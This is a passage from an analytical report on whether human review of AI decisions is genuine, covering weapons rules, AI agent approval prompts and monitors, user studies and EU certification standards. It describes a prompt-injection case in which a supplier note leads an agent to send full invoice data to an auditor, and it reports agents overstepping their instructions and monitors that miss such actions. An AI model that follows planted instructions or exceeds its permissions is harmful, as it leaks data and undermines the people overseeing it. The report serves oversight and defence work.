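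In the United Nations transcript, the chair explains that personnel must "have themselves determined" an excluded group of targets, which could help a little. A strict reader could argue that an officer who approves a machine's proposal unread has determined nothing, but a state that wanted the exemption would read the phrase differently. The definition lists identifying, selecting and engaging a target as separate functions, and Sari sees a related risk that a state could have a human contribute nominally to one of them and claim that the system is no longer autonomous. He would treat identification as part of selection.

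An approval requirement looks weaker on the scale proposed by Amoroso and Tamburrini. At the highest of their five levels of human control, a person selects and attacks the target. At the second, a program suggests several targets and a person chooses among them. At the third, a program selects the target and a person approves it. Their default rule requires one of the top two levels, so an approval requirement would need a special justification, even though a system with one may fall outside the Geneva definition altogether. Their scale also has a gap, since a designer could move a system up a level by showing the officer three proposals instead of one.

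Lawmakers can close the loophole by testing whether the human review is genuine, or by applying the rule whether or not a human took part. Colorado has largely done the second for civilian decisions. Countries drafting the weapons rules could similarly require the same standards of training, testing and verification whether software proposes targets to people or selects them itself. This would remove the incentive to add a person who only rubber-stamps the software's proposals. It would also weaken the incentive to add one who reviews them properly, so the drafters would still need a way to tell the two apart.

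### A counterfactual test

In most of the hard cases, it is enough to ask whether the outcome would probably have differed if the recommendation had been wrong in a way the reviewer could discover. This comparison keeps the workload, screen, deadline and bonus scheme the same and changes only the fact that makes the recommendation wrong.

The careful loan officer passes despite never having overridden a recommendation. The officer who loses money for overriding fails except on glaring errors, and the clerk who approves 200 unread files fails completely. Missing authority, too little time and inattention all let wrong recommendations through, so an organisation can't pass by improving only the condition that a regulator happens to check.

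Whether the commander's involvement was genuine depends on which decision we mean. The launch was a genuine human decision, because the commander would presumably have called it off if scouts had reported refugees in the valley. But if one of the guns had been a tractor, only the drones, not the commander, could have spared it. The drones therefore decided whether to strike each object, regardless of who is recorded as having made that decision.

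"Could discover" should mean what a reviewer could have discovered with the evidence and time that the organisation could reasonably have provided. If it meant what the reviewer could discover from the screen, an employer could pass by showing almost nothing, because no error would then be discoverable. The review by the recruiter with the machine-written summaries would pass easily. People will disagree about what is reasonable, and an army at war will give a different answer from a bank.

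Another weakness of the test is that a reviewer who rejects 60 per cent of recommendations at random passes it, because they would probably have rejected a wrong one. A reviewer who rejects everything also passes. The test should therefore also require that the reviewer would have been clearly less likely to reject the recommendation if it had been right.

Asking only about the outcome can also give one person credit for another's work. Suppose two employees must both agree before a company closes a driver's account, and one of them is excellent. A wrong closure would probably fail even if the other employee were asleep. To assess the second employee, we have to ask whether they would have objected and, separately, whether their objection would have stood, since someone can object without having the authority to stop the closure.

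Whether a reviewer passes the test also depends on the kind of error. A loan officer might notice a misplaced decimal point but not an unfair assumption about part-time workers, so anyone who applies the test has to say which kinds of error matter. Nobody can observe what a reviewer would have done in a case that did not happen, so we always have to infer the answer for a single decision from how that reviewer behaves in similar ones.

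The test is of little use for decisions where "wrong" has no agreed meaning. Two fair-minded managers could disagree about whether a late employee deserves a warning, and neither would have made an error that a colleague could discover. The test also takes no account of the value of a hearing. A reviewer could pass it by catching every factual mistake in the carer's application without ever reading the letter that explains the eight-year gap. A rule meant to guarantee the applicant a hearing must therefore require one separately.

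## Approving the actions of AI agents

A loan officer usually considers one recommendation and one file, while a person supervising an AI agent may get an approval request every few seconds, each about a small step in an unfinished task. Most of the evidence on how people handle these requests comes from software developers, who use coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to write and run programs. But a company that lets an agent pay its invoices has to choose among the same arrangements for approving its actions.

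### Five ways to arrange approval

In the most familiar arrangement, the agent prepares a step, such as sending an email, and shows the person a prompt. The person can allow the step, refuse it or, in some products, tell the agent to stop asking about steps of that kind. This click is the last chance to prevent harm from an email, but the prompt may look the same for a document edit that can be undone by restoring a saved version.

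Many approval prompts are hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 31 cases, the prompt showed a command but not what the command would do to the user's files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

An agent can also present a plan and wait for approval before starting. The person sees the intended steps and can change the goal, the method or the tools before the agent acts. But a plan to "pay all invoices due on Friday" doesn't list the invoices the agent will find. Unless the agent stops again before paying, the person has approved irreversible payments before anyone knew which invoices they would cover.

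With standing permissions, the person sets limits in advance and sees nothing while the agent stays within them. The limits can be a spending cap, a list of allowed tools or a list of places the agent may connect to. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a network policy that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. The person can tighten the limits at any time, but a payment below the cap may become irreversible before anyone looks at it. Baum and Laux suggest that limits set in advance may still work for agents that act too fast and on too large a scale for people to correct them in real time.

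With automatic screening, software decides which actions a person needs to see. OpenAI's Codex agent works inside a sandbox, a restricted area that limits what its commands can reach. According to OpenAI, when Codex needs to go outside the sandbox, a separate reviewer agent approves or refuses the request and gives a reason. If the reviewer refuses, Codex must find a safer method or stop and ask the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) includes an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. Only three of the 10,000 actions led to a question for a human.

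Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar system in Claude Code. The agent can read files and make edits inside the project folder without a check, and the user can review and undo those edits. A classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and risky, checks most other actions. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to the user. If the classifier wrongly allows an irreversible action, the action takes effect without a human having seen it.

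Finally, a person can review the work afterwards, using the results and perhaps a log. This suits drafts and code, which people can test before releasing them. Reviewing a payment that has already been made mostly helps with later payments. Later review can also reveal patterns that no single case shows, which is why Gaube and colleagues want a separate layer of oversight that looks at results collected over days or weeks.

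An organisation can combine these arrangements and require human approval only for actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that only 0.8 per cent of agents' actions through its programming interface were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions would need about four approvals. The estimate comes from Anthropic's own model, which judged each action separately, and almost half of the actions were in software engineering. A much higher share of a bill-paying agent's actions would be irreversible.

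### What users do with the prompts

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier post put the figure at 93 per cent. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents. They may read plans more carefully, though a plan also contains more to disagree with, and users lose little by rejecting one because the work hasn't started.

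Users also turn off approval prompts more often as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, users go from interrupting 5 per cent of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages) to interrupting 9 per cent. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the work and intervening when needed.

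That is plausible, but an interruption doesn't always mean the user caught a mistake. In 32 per cent of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17 per cent Claude was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

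*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports independent evidence from interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skimmed them and 21 per cent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Many respondents supervised the agent in other ways, with 69 per cent interrupting or redirecting it while it worked and 52 per cent checking the result afterwards. These habits are self-reported, so the true level of care is probably lower.

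Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 60 per cent of these seven. When a model let routine actions through and referred the others to participants, they blocked 54 per cent.

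A third group set standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. It blocked only 40 per cent of the seven actions, even though its rules were not permissive. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were prompted about. They saw fewer prompts than people who approved everything, but the saving was no longer reliable once Yan counted the time spent setting rules.

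These results are weak evidence against spending caps, because participants couldn't set any. They had to choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for all spending, and "ask" is a sensible answer to such a broad question. Some approvals were also reasonable. Most participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers might welcome.

### What an approval rate can't tell us

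Users who approve 97 per cent of requests aren't necessarily careless, and neither is a loan officer who always agrees with accurate software. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approved about 99 per cent of requests, a higher rate than Claude Code's users, and boredom can't explain that. The same reviewer refused 90 per cent of invented cases in which agents overstepped their instructions, so its high approval rate in ordinary use mostly reflects what agents usually ask for. But a high rate doesn't show that an agent is trustworthy either, because someone who approves by default would also approve a bad agent's requests. Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since they may only show fatigue.

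Planted errors provide better evidence of whether people check what they approve. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it, while automatic screening blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

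This is strong evidence that most of the testers weren't reading. It probably overstates the problem for people working on their own projects, since the testers had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it sells the product and has made automatic screening the default for many customers. Participants in Yan's study did much better, with 18 prompts in plain language instead of dozens of technical commands. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but the number and wording of prompts are likely reasons for the gap.

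In Anthropic's experiment, adding the testers' check to the automatic screening would have stopped only six more commands, 943 instead of 937. The other 110 would have passed both checks.

Automatic screening has its own weaknesses. An earlier version of the classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to the deletion of earlier work. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer agent does not guarantee security and should not be relied on against a model that strategically hides its intentions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

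### What should a person approve?

A clerk reviewing a benefit claim can read the whole file, but an AI agent may take hundreds of small actions toward a single goal. Those actions can be harmful in combination even if each one is harmless.

In an example from Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues' *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the company's auditor only the totals. A supplier's note contains planted instructions, and the agent copies the full invoice data into a report. It then asks for permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is correct, the agent is allowed to send email, and the file has an ordinary name. The user can't tell from the permission request that the file contains the data they said must not be sent.

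Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of approval prompt on 80 volunteers, who each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful. Participants approved 55 per cent of the harmful requests when they saw a conventional short description, and 43 per cent when they saw the exact details of the action. Adding the user's original instructions and a full log reduced the approval rate to 33 per cent. The rate fell to 24 per cent with a display that contained the same facts as the log but also stated the combined effect and linked it to the earlier steps.

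Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The advantage of the linked display over the log was uncertain, and the linked display made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of several steps. Better information also slowed the median decision, from 16 seconds with the short description to 33 with the linked display. Participants also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests. Half of the requests they reviewed were harmful, so they had more reason to stay alert than most employees do.

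If an agent describes a transfer as a routine supplier payment, a reviewer who reads only that description is relying on the agent to report its own mistakes. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 63 per cent of respondents sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they claimed. The linked display took its facts from a separate record of the agent's actions. Anthropic similarly removes Claude's explanations before its classifier judges an action, so that a persuasive explanation can't lead to a wrong decision. A human reviewer also needs the recorded facts, preferably before reading the agent's reasons.

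An agent can produce more in an hour than its supervisor can read in a day, so the supervisor cannot review everything. By the time the supervisor finds a mistake, later steps may depend on it. The agent therefore has to stop for approval at some point, and where it stops determines what the supervisor can judge.

It is usually best to ask the user to approve an effect on the outside world, together with the steps leading to it, just before the effect becomes hard to undo. A single command is often too small to judge, and a plan comes too early. In the auditor example, the user would not need to approve each row the agent read or copied. They would get one request to send the auditor a file built from the full invoice data, shown next to their instruction to send only totals. If the agent groups several effects into one request, the user must be able to refuse one without refusing the rest.

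### Three hundred payments and one employee

Suppose a company's agent reads incoming invoices, compares them with purchase orders and proposes 300 payments a day. One employee must approve each payment. This meets the first of the seven conditions, because the approval comes before the payment takes effect.

The company's rules also give the employee authority to refuse any payment, but that authority is weaker in practice. Suppliers complain when payments are late, and a manager asks the employee to explain every delay, whereas approving a doubtful invoice causes no trouble that day.

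To check an agent's work independently, the employee needs access to the original records. If the agent reports that an invoice matches an order, the employee can compare the invoice, the order and the delivery note. The supplier's bank details are harder to check because the company's own records may be wrong. If the agent updated them last week after reading an email, today's payment will match those records even if the email was fraudulent. Somebody has to confirm the change with the supplier, using a telephone number that the company already had.

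To be competent, the employee needs to know the suppliers and the agent's typical mistakes, such as reading a credit note as a bill. An experienced bookkeeper would know the suppliers, but the company has to collect the agent's past errors and share them with the employee.

The arrangement fails because the employee has too little time for each payment. Six hours of uninterrupted review allow 72 seconds each, enough to compare two amounts but not to find out whether a delivery arrived. The employee therefore cannot actually consider the difficult invoices. They are also unlikely to actually consider many of the easy ones, since Anthropic's testers became less careful after far fewer prompts. Although the employee's name is on all 300 approvals, they can fairly be held responsible only for errors that someone could find in 72 seconds, and the manager who set the workload should be responsible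 for the rest.

The company could instead let the agent pay an invoice without asking if it meets four limits:

- it matches an order and a delivery record
- the supplier's bank details have not changed since a person last confirmed them
- the amount is below 2,000 euros
- the day's automatic payments stay below a fixed total

The fixed total matters because 270 payments of just under 2,000 euros would add up to almost 540,000 euros a day.

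If 270 invoices meet the limits, the employee reviews the other 30, which takes five hours at ten minutes each. The employee can use the remaining hour to check 12 randomly chosen automatic payments for five minutes each. If the agent holds its payments until the end of the day, the employee can still stop any found to be wrong.

Whether this catches more errors depends on how well the limits separate doubtful invoices from ordinary ones. Suppose six of the 300 payments are wrong. An employee with 72 seconds per payment might catch two of them, while one with ten minutes per exception might catch 80% of the wrong payments among the exceptions. Using the limits then catches more errors if at least three of the six wrong payments are exceptions, because the employee would catch 2.4 of those three on average. If only one or two are exceptions because the rest look ordinary, approving each payment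 individually catches more, at least until the employee gets tired.

The company can find out whether the limits catch errors by thoroughly checking a random sample of last month's payments and seeing which of the wrong ones would have gone to the employee under those limits. Nobody will have judged most of the payments individually, but a company may reasonably take that risk with its own money.

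### When the agent decides about a person

A decision about a freelancer's invoice is different because it may affect that person's livelihood. Suppose the agent classifies the invoice as suspected fraud, withholds payment and removes the freelancer from the list of approved suppliers. The approval prompts cover only the payments the agent proposes, so the employee never sees the invoice. If the loss of income is serious enough, the company has made a solely automated decision with a significant effect, however carefully the employee reviewed the other 299 invoices.

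Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, says in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) that using an agent does not by itself bring a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* explains that whether Article 22 applies depends on the decision's effects and how far a human meaningfully took part. Freshfields' *Autonomous AI agents and the GDPR* adds that the AEPD wants organisations to assess actions that affect people indirectly or through later processes. Under the SCHUFA ruling, if an agent labels a freelancer's account as fraudulent, that label may itself be the decision if it determines what happens to the freelancer.

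An approval prompt can prevent a decision from being solely automated if the employee considers the affected freelancer's case and can change the result. Approving a plan to "screen all invoices and block suspicious suppliers" is not enough, because the employee hasn't seen any individual case yet. Having a second automated system check the agent's actions doesn't count either, and a person's review after the decision is only human intervention, which doesn't change the fact that the decision was solely automated. Standing limits could be enough if they are simple rules, such as refusing any invoice without an order number, but not if the agent has to judge how suspicious someone looks.

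The approval prompt must also be about the decision. An employee who approves "send email to supplier" after checking the address has approved sending the message, but may not have considered the accusation in it. Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection guidance from the Spanish AEPD* describes the AEPD's "rule of 2", under which an agent should not process uncontrolled information, access sensitive information and act automatically all at once without safeguards. Human approval before the agent acts is one possible safeguard, but an employee could give it after checking only for a data leak, without considering whether the accusation was true.

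Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI* (2026) lists greater use of automated decision-making among the risks the ICO sees in agents, and notes that organisations remain responsible for what their agents do. In the UK, the company could usually offer the required safeguards and let the agent withhold the payment. In the EU, the company would need either an Article 22 exception or an employee to genuinely review the decision before the agent blocked the freelancer.

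## What a standard for certifying human oversight would have to say

A company whose employee properly reviews an AI agent's payments may still have to convince its insurer, its suppliers or a regulator that the review is proper. A certificate could save each of them from having to investigate, provided it rests on a standard precise enough for two assessors to reach the same verdict on the same company. The EU's AI Act contains part of such a standard. It requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of the tools employers use to score job applicants and lenders use to assess borrowers.

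### The provider's duties under Article 14

Article 14 applies to the provider, the company that develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee the system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
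- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state

A provider can give reviewers much of what they need to understand an AI system by supplying a manual that lists its known weaknesses and a screen that flags unusual results. For example, the maker of a hiring tool could warn that long employment gaps lower a candidate's score, but it can't make a manager read the warning.

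The duty on automation bias is the weakest of the five because it covers only awareness. A permanent notice on the screen would arguably satisfy it, even though neither training nor explicit instructions eliminated the bias in the studies Green reviewed.

Interpretation is the easiest ability to test. The provider can show managers a score of 43 and ask what it means. If half of them think it is the applicant's percentage chance of doing the job well, when it is a rank among applicants, the provider needs a better screen.

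The ability to override depends on both the provider, which builds the override function, and the employer, which decides whether anyone may use it. Reversing an output also requires that its effects can be undone, which is not true of an email that the recipient has read.

A stop button is harder to design for an AI agent than for a machine on a factory floor. If an employee halts the agent after 140 of 300 payments, the company needs to know which suppliers it has paid and whether the 141st transfer went through. Stopping in a safe state might mean that the agent completes the current transfer, holds the rest, and lists which payments it made and which it held.

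How to test these abilities is still an open question. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight is effective. An assessor using a checklist could mark all five abilities as present without watching anyone review a case.

Article 14 is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. If each person independently catches 60 per cent of false matches, only 16 per cent get past both. If the second person sees the first one's answer and always agrees, 40 per cent get past, the same as with one person. The Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows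 both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator.

The two-person rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. In these areas, a false match can lead to arrest or deportation.

### The deployer's duties, and when they begin

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". Support could reasonably include enough time, but the article doesn't mention time or workload. It also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when carrying out the oversight measures the provider has indicated. An employer that gives one manager 300 applications a day would probably rely on that freedom.

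Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for an appropriate period of at least six months. The Cigna patient waited seven months for an independent reviewer to overturn the denial, so a company that kept its logs for only the minimum period could have deleted the evidence by then. An automatic log may also record when somebody clicked but not what they had opened.

Both articles were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, legislators separated the AI Omnibus from the wider Digital Omnibus package so that it would take effect before the August deadline. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems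 in sensitive areas such as employment, credit and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

For systems already on the market by those dates, the Act will apply only once their design changes significantly, and the provider may keep selling new copies of the same model in the meantime. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore remain outside both articles for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

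The AI Omnibus also softened a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Organisations must now take measures to support that understanding, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 keeps its stricter wording on the competence and training of people who oversee high-risk systems.

An agent that pays invoices is probably not a high-risk system, although one that decides whether to drop a freelancer might be. A certificate would therefore be voluntary for most agent approvals.

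### The technical standards so far

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a harmonised standard translates legal requirements into technical specifications that providers can use to show compliance. Once the EU has published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal, a system that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The people who write the standard therefore settle much of what "effective" oversight means in practice.

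One draft standard originally covered human oversight, logging and transparency. *Human oversight guideline* (2025), interim advice to companies from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, still referred to that combined draft. Oversight now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3. The German standards body DIN published it on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October.

The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) covers much more than the five abilities. It has headings for how fast a person must react, what to do when real-time intervention is technically infeasible, and reviewers' overload. It lists testing for automation bias separately from awareness of it. For biometric identification, it lists ways to keep reviewers independent of each other or of the system, and technical barriers that stop anyone from using an unreviewed match.

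The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. It has no separate category for routine approval, which fits Baum and Laux's view that oversight is corrective. But this omission could leave a company that relies on approval prompts with less guidance than one that relies on a dashboard.

The draft may also become a standard with few changes. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure in which a draft that gets a positive response in the public enquiry can skip the formal vote, and the committee deals with comments in the next edition. If the European standards bodies use this procedure for the oversight draft, the committee would not address a reader's September objection to a weak test for automation bias until that edition.

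ISO/IEC (2025) has drafted *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (42105). It contains recommendations rather than requirements, so an assessor can't fail an organisation for ignoring it. ISO has also registered an early project to set requirements for how organisations run human-machine teams, which is closer to what a deployer would need.

Organisations can already be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, which covers their management system for AI, meaning their policies, responsibilities and procedures for improvement. SIST (2026), Slovenia's standards body, published the European version in May. According to the AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)*, a companion standard of 2025 sets requirements for the bodies that issue the certificates. An insurer with a well-run procedure for managing AI could earn a certificate even if its doctors signed denials in batches.

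The table compares these instruments with two others. Article 42 of the GDPR provides for voluntary certification of how an organisation processes personal data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which covers AI in general and sets no pass mark for people who approve an agent's actions.

| Instrument | What it mainly tests | Who checks or certifies |
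|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Design | Usually the provider itself; outside bodies for some biometric systems and regulated products |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Staffing, monitoring and records | Public authorities; no certificate |
| Draft European oversight standard | Design and documentation, with some testing for automation bias | The same as for Article 14 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management procedures and paperwork | Private certification bodies |
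| ISO/IEC 42105 (draft) | Nothing, since it is guidance | Nobody |
| NIST framework | Nothing, since it is voluntary guidance | Nobody |
| GDPR, Article 42 | Data processing in use; the approved criteria determine how far this includes performance | Accredited bodies or data protection authorities |

Outside assessors have a small role under the AI Act. Among stand-alone high-risk systems, they can currently assess only biometric ones. The AI Omnibus created a code for bodies competent to assess "Agentic AI", but they can use it only together with a code for a regulated product or a biometric system. A company therefore can't get an official AI Act certificate for its invoice agent, even from a body with the agentic AI code.

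### Certifying a product and certifying its use

Two employers buy the same hiring tool. One gives a recruiter ten applications a day, and the recruiter opens every CV. The other gives a manager 300 a day and asks every evening why the list isn't finished. An assessor who examined only the product would miss this difference, because both offices have the same explanations, override button and manual.

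The provider could also test the tool on volunteers, which would at least reveal a misleading screen. But volunteers with ten minutes per application would show only what the tool makes possible, not what the manager with 300 applications will do. According to DIN's summary, the draft European standard is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It includes oversight measures that the provider specifies and deployers carry out.

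Armed forces already assess a weapon separately from each use of it. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. A weapon that passes this review can still be used unlawfully, so a commander must also judge each attack. The testing and approvals that the Pentagon's directive requires also come before any particular attack.

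A review can also tie approval to conditions, for example that units use the weapon only at sea. A standard for civilian oversight could do the same. The provider's certificate would list the conditions under which people reliably caught the system's errors, such as no more than six applications an hour with the CV on screen. A separate certificate for the deployer would confirm that its office keeps to those conditions and that its reviewers catch errors as reliably.

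The comparison is limited because a state reviews its own weapons and seldom publishes the results, so outsiders can't rely on its reviews as they would on a certificate. The states in Geneva also dropped a provision on legal reviews of modified systems from their September text, which removed the check most relevant to software that changes after approval.

GDPR certification may be the best existing way to certify how an AI system is used, because it covers what an organisation does with personal data. A data protection authority or the European Data Protection Board approves the criteria, a certificate lasts at most three years, and its holder remains fully responsible for complying with the law. A lender could in principle have its review of loan refusals certified this way, if somebody wrote suitable criteria.

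### A specimen standard for agent approvals

The following eight clauses are for a deployer whose AI agent asks people to approve its actions. Some adapt existing rules, which apply only in certain jurisdictions, and the others are proposals.

1. Scope and unit of decision. The certificate names the agent, the office and the kinds of action that need approval. Each approval covers one effect on the outside world, and a reviewer can refuse any item in a batch separately. A decision with a significant effect on a person always gets its own approval. *Partly existing:* the ICO's draft guidance requires involvement in every such decision if it is not to count as solely automated. The rest is a proposal.
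2. Authority. The reviewer can refuse or change any action, and nothing happens until they answer. The employer doesn't penalise refusals made in good faith. *Partly existing:* EU, UK and Californian rules require authority. The ban on penalties is a proposal.
3. Information. The reviewer sees the recorded effect of the action, the instructions the agent received and at least one relevant source that the agent did not write. *Partly existing:* California requires analysis of other relevant information, and Colorado requires primary evidence. The recorded effect is a proposal.
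4. Time budget. The employer measures how long a careful review takes and never assigns more reviews than fit into the working day. *Proposal:* the Dutch regulator's guide covers time without setting a limit, and the draft European standard has a heading on overload.
5. Training. Reviewers learn the subject, the agent's limits and its past errors, and they pass a practical test before they start. *Partly existing:* Article 26 and the ICO require training. The test is a proposal.
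6. Minimum detection rate. Reviewers catch at least a stated share of each serious kind of error, and wrongly refuse no more than a stated share of correct actions. *Proposal.*
7. Records. The company keeps what the reviewer saw and opened, how long they took, what they decided and a brief reason, for as long as anyone can challenge the decision. *Partly existing:* the AI Act requires logs, and the GDPR requires organisations to be able to prove compliance. The contents are a proposal.
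8. Re-certification. The certificate expires after a fixed period. A significant change in the agent, its permissions, the workload or the review team triggers a new test. *Partly existing:* GDPR certificates expire, and design changes matter under the AI Act. The triggers for workload and staff are proposals.

The standard would first have to define the unit of decision, because the other clauses depend on it. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs a person's confirmation to change lanes, chooses its route unless the person objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. A certificate stating that the car has "a human in the loop" would be true of lane changes but not of braking. Certifying an AI agent for "supervised payments" would be just as unclear if nobody approved changes to suppliers' bank details. Gaube and colleagues' template for documenting who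 oversees an AI system and how could serve as the scope statement.

An assessor can check the time budget with arithmetic. If careful review of a payment takes ten minutes, 300 payments a day take 50 hours, which requires nine employees who each review for six hours. A company with one reviewer fails, but it can pass by hiring more or by setting limits that send only 30 payments a day to review. A company could understate the ten minutes by timing a careless reviewer, so the assessor should accept a time only if reviewers also reached the required detection rate at that pace.

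How high that rate should be depends on the harm that missed errors would cause. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, so a standard shouldn't treat every error alike. Suppose three of the 30 payments each day are wrong, and each is worth 1,500 euros. If the company can tolerate losing 900 of those 4,500 euros, its reviewers must catch 80 per cent of the errors. A fraudulent change of bank details could expose a supplier's whole account, so reviewers would need to catch a higher share of those than of duplicate stationery bills.

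Financial loss is a poor basis for setting the threshold rate for decisions about people. A company that wrongly bars a freelancer may lose almost nothing, while the freelancer loses an income, so a regulator or an elected body should set the rate. Where the law guarantees the freelancer a hearing, the scope statement should include the hearing as a separate duty.

A certificate also goes out of date. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on audits of whether AI systems keep working when conditions change. It notes that changes in the data, the model or its surroundings after deployment can make earlier results unrepresentative. Assessments of human reviewers can become outdated too. For example, doubling the reviewers' workload may ruin the review even if the software stays the same.

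Even an improvement to the agent can justify retesting, since people check less when errors become rare. Vendors may update agents every few weeks, so a full audit each time would be impractical. A short test after each major update and a full audit every year or two would be more realistic.

### Would a certificate do more harm than good?

Green's complaint that oversight policies make flawed systems look legitimate applies even more strongly to a certificate, because a certificate is meant to reassure. Certification might even weaken the review, if employees react to a certified agent the way the cadets in the aircraft experiment reacted to an adviser described as extensively tested.

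A narrow claim reduces this danger. Owotogbe and colleagues want auditors to specify what they assessed, under which conditions and what counted as acceptable, because success under one kind of disturbance doesn't establish success under another. An oversight certificate could state that in March reviewers in the Lyon office caught 84 per cent of false bank details and wrongly refused 3 per cent of correct payments, which is much more informative than "human-supervised AI". Many customers will still notice only the logo, so courts and regulators should not treat the certificate as proof that anyone properly reviewed a particular case. The GDPR's rule that a certificate leaves its holder fully responsible is worth copying.

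A company could also game the thresholds. It could plant errors that are easy to spot, warn its staff about the test, or move its hardest cases outside the certified scope. It could raise the detection rate by telling reviewers to refuse anything doubtful, although the limit on wrong refusals would restrain that. Certification bodies have an incentive to be lenient because the companies they assess pay them. The standard should therefore require the assessor to choose the errors and the test date, and a public authority should occasionally repeat the test.

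Some companies will still game the standard. But employers already measure their reviewers, usually by speed, and Cigna's monthly scorecards show that this can encourage cursory reviews. To game a detection rate, a company still needs reviewers who can catch some errors. Publishing the rates without setting a pass mark would reduce the temptation to aim for the bare minimum, but a supplier or job applicant would then have to judge whether a rate of 70 per cent is good enough.

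The most practical objection is the burden on small organisations. Even if a firm with one bookkeeper and ten invoices a day planted an error in every twentieth invoice, it would need 100 working days to plant 50. The AI Omnibus addresses a similar problem for providers by letting all small and medium-sized ones use a simplified quality management system, which only the smallest firms could use before.

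Small deployers could rely on the provider's test if they kept to the test conditions. The bookkeeper would need to show that the workload was low enough and that the original invoices were on screen, which would take an afternoon. Several small firms could instead share a test in which all their bookkeepers review the same set of prepared cases. Neither option would reveal a bookkeeper who had stopped paying attention at work. That may be an acceptable risk for ordinary payments. But the employer's size matters little to a rejected job applicant, so a small employer should still have to carry out a genuine review, with a cheaper way to prove that it did.

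## How to audit whether reviewers exercise judgement

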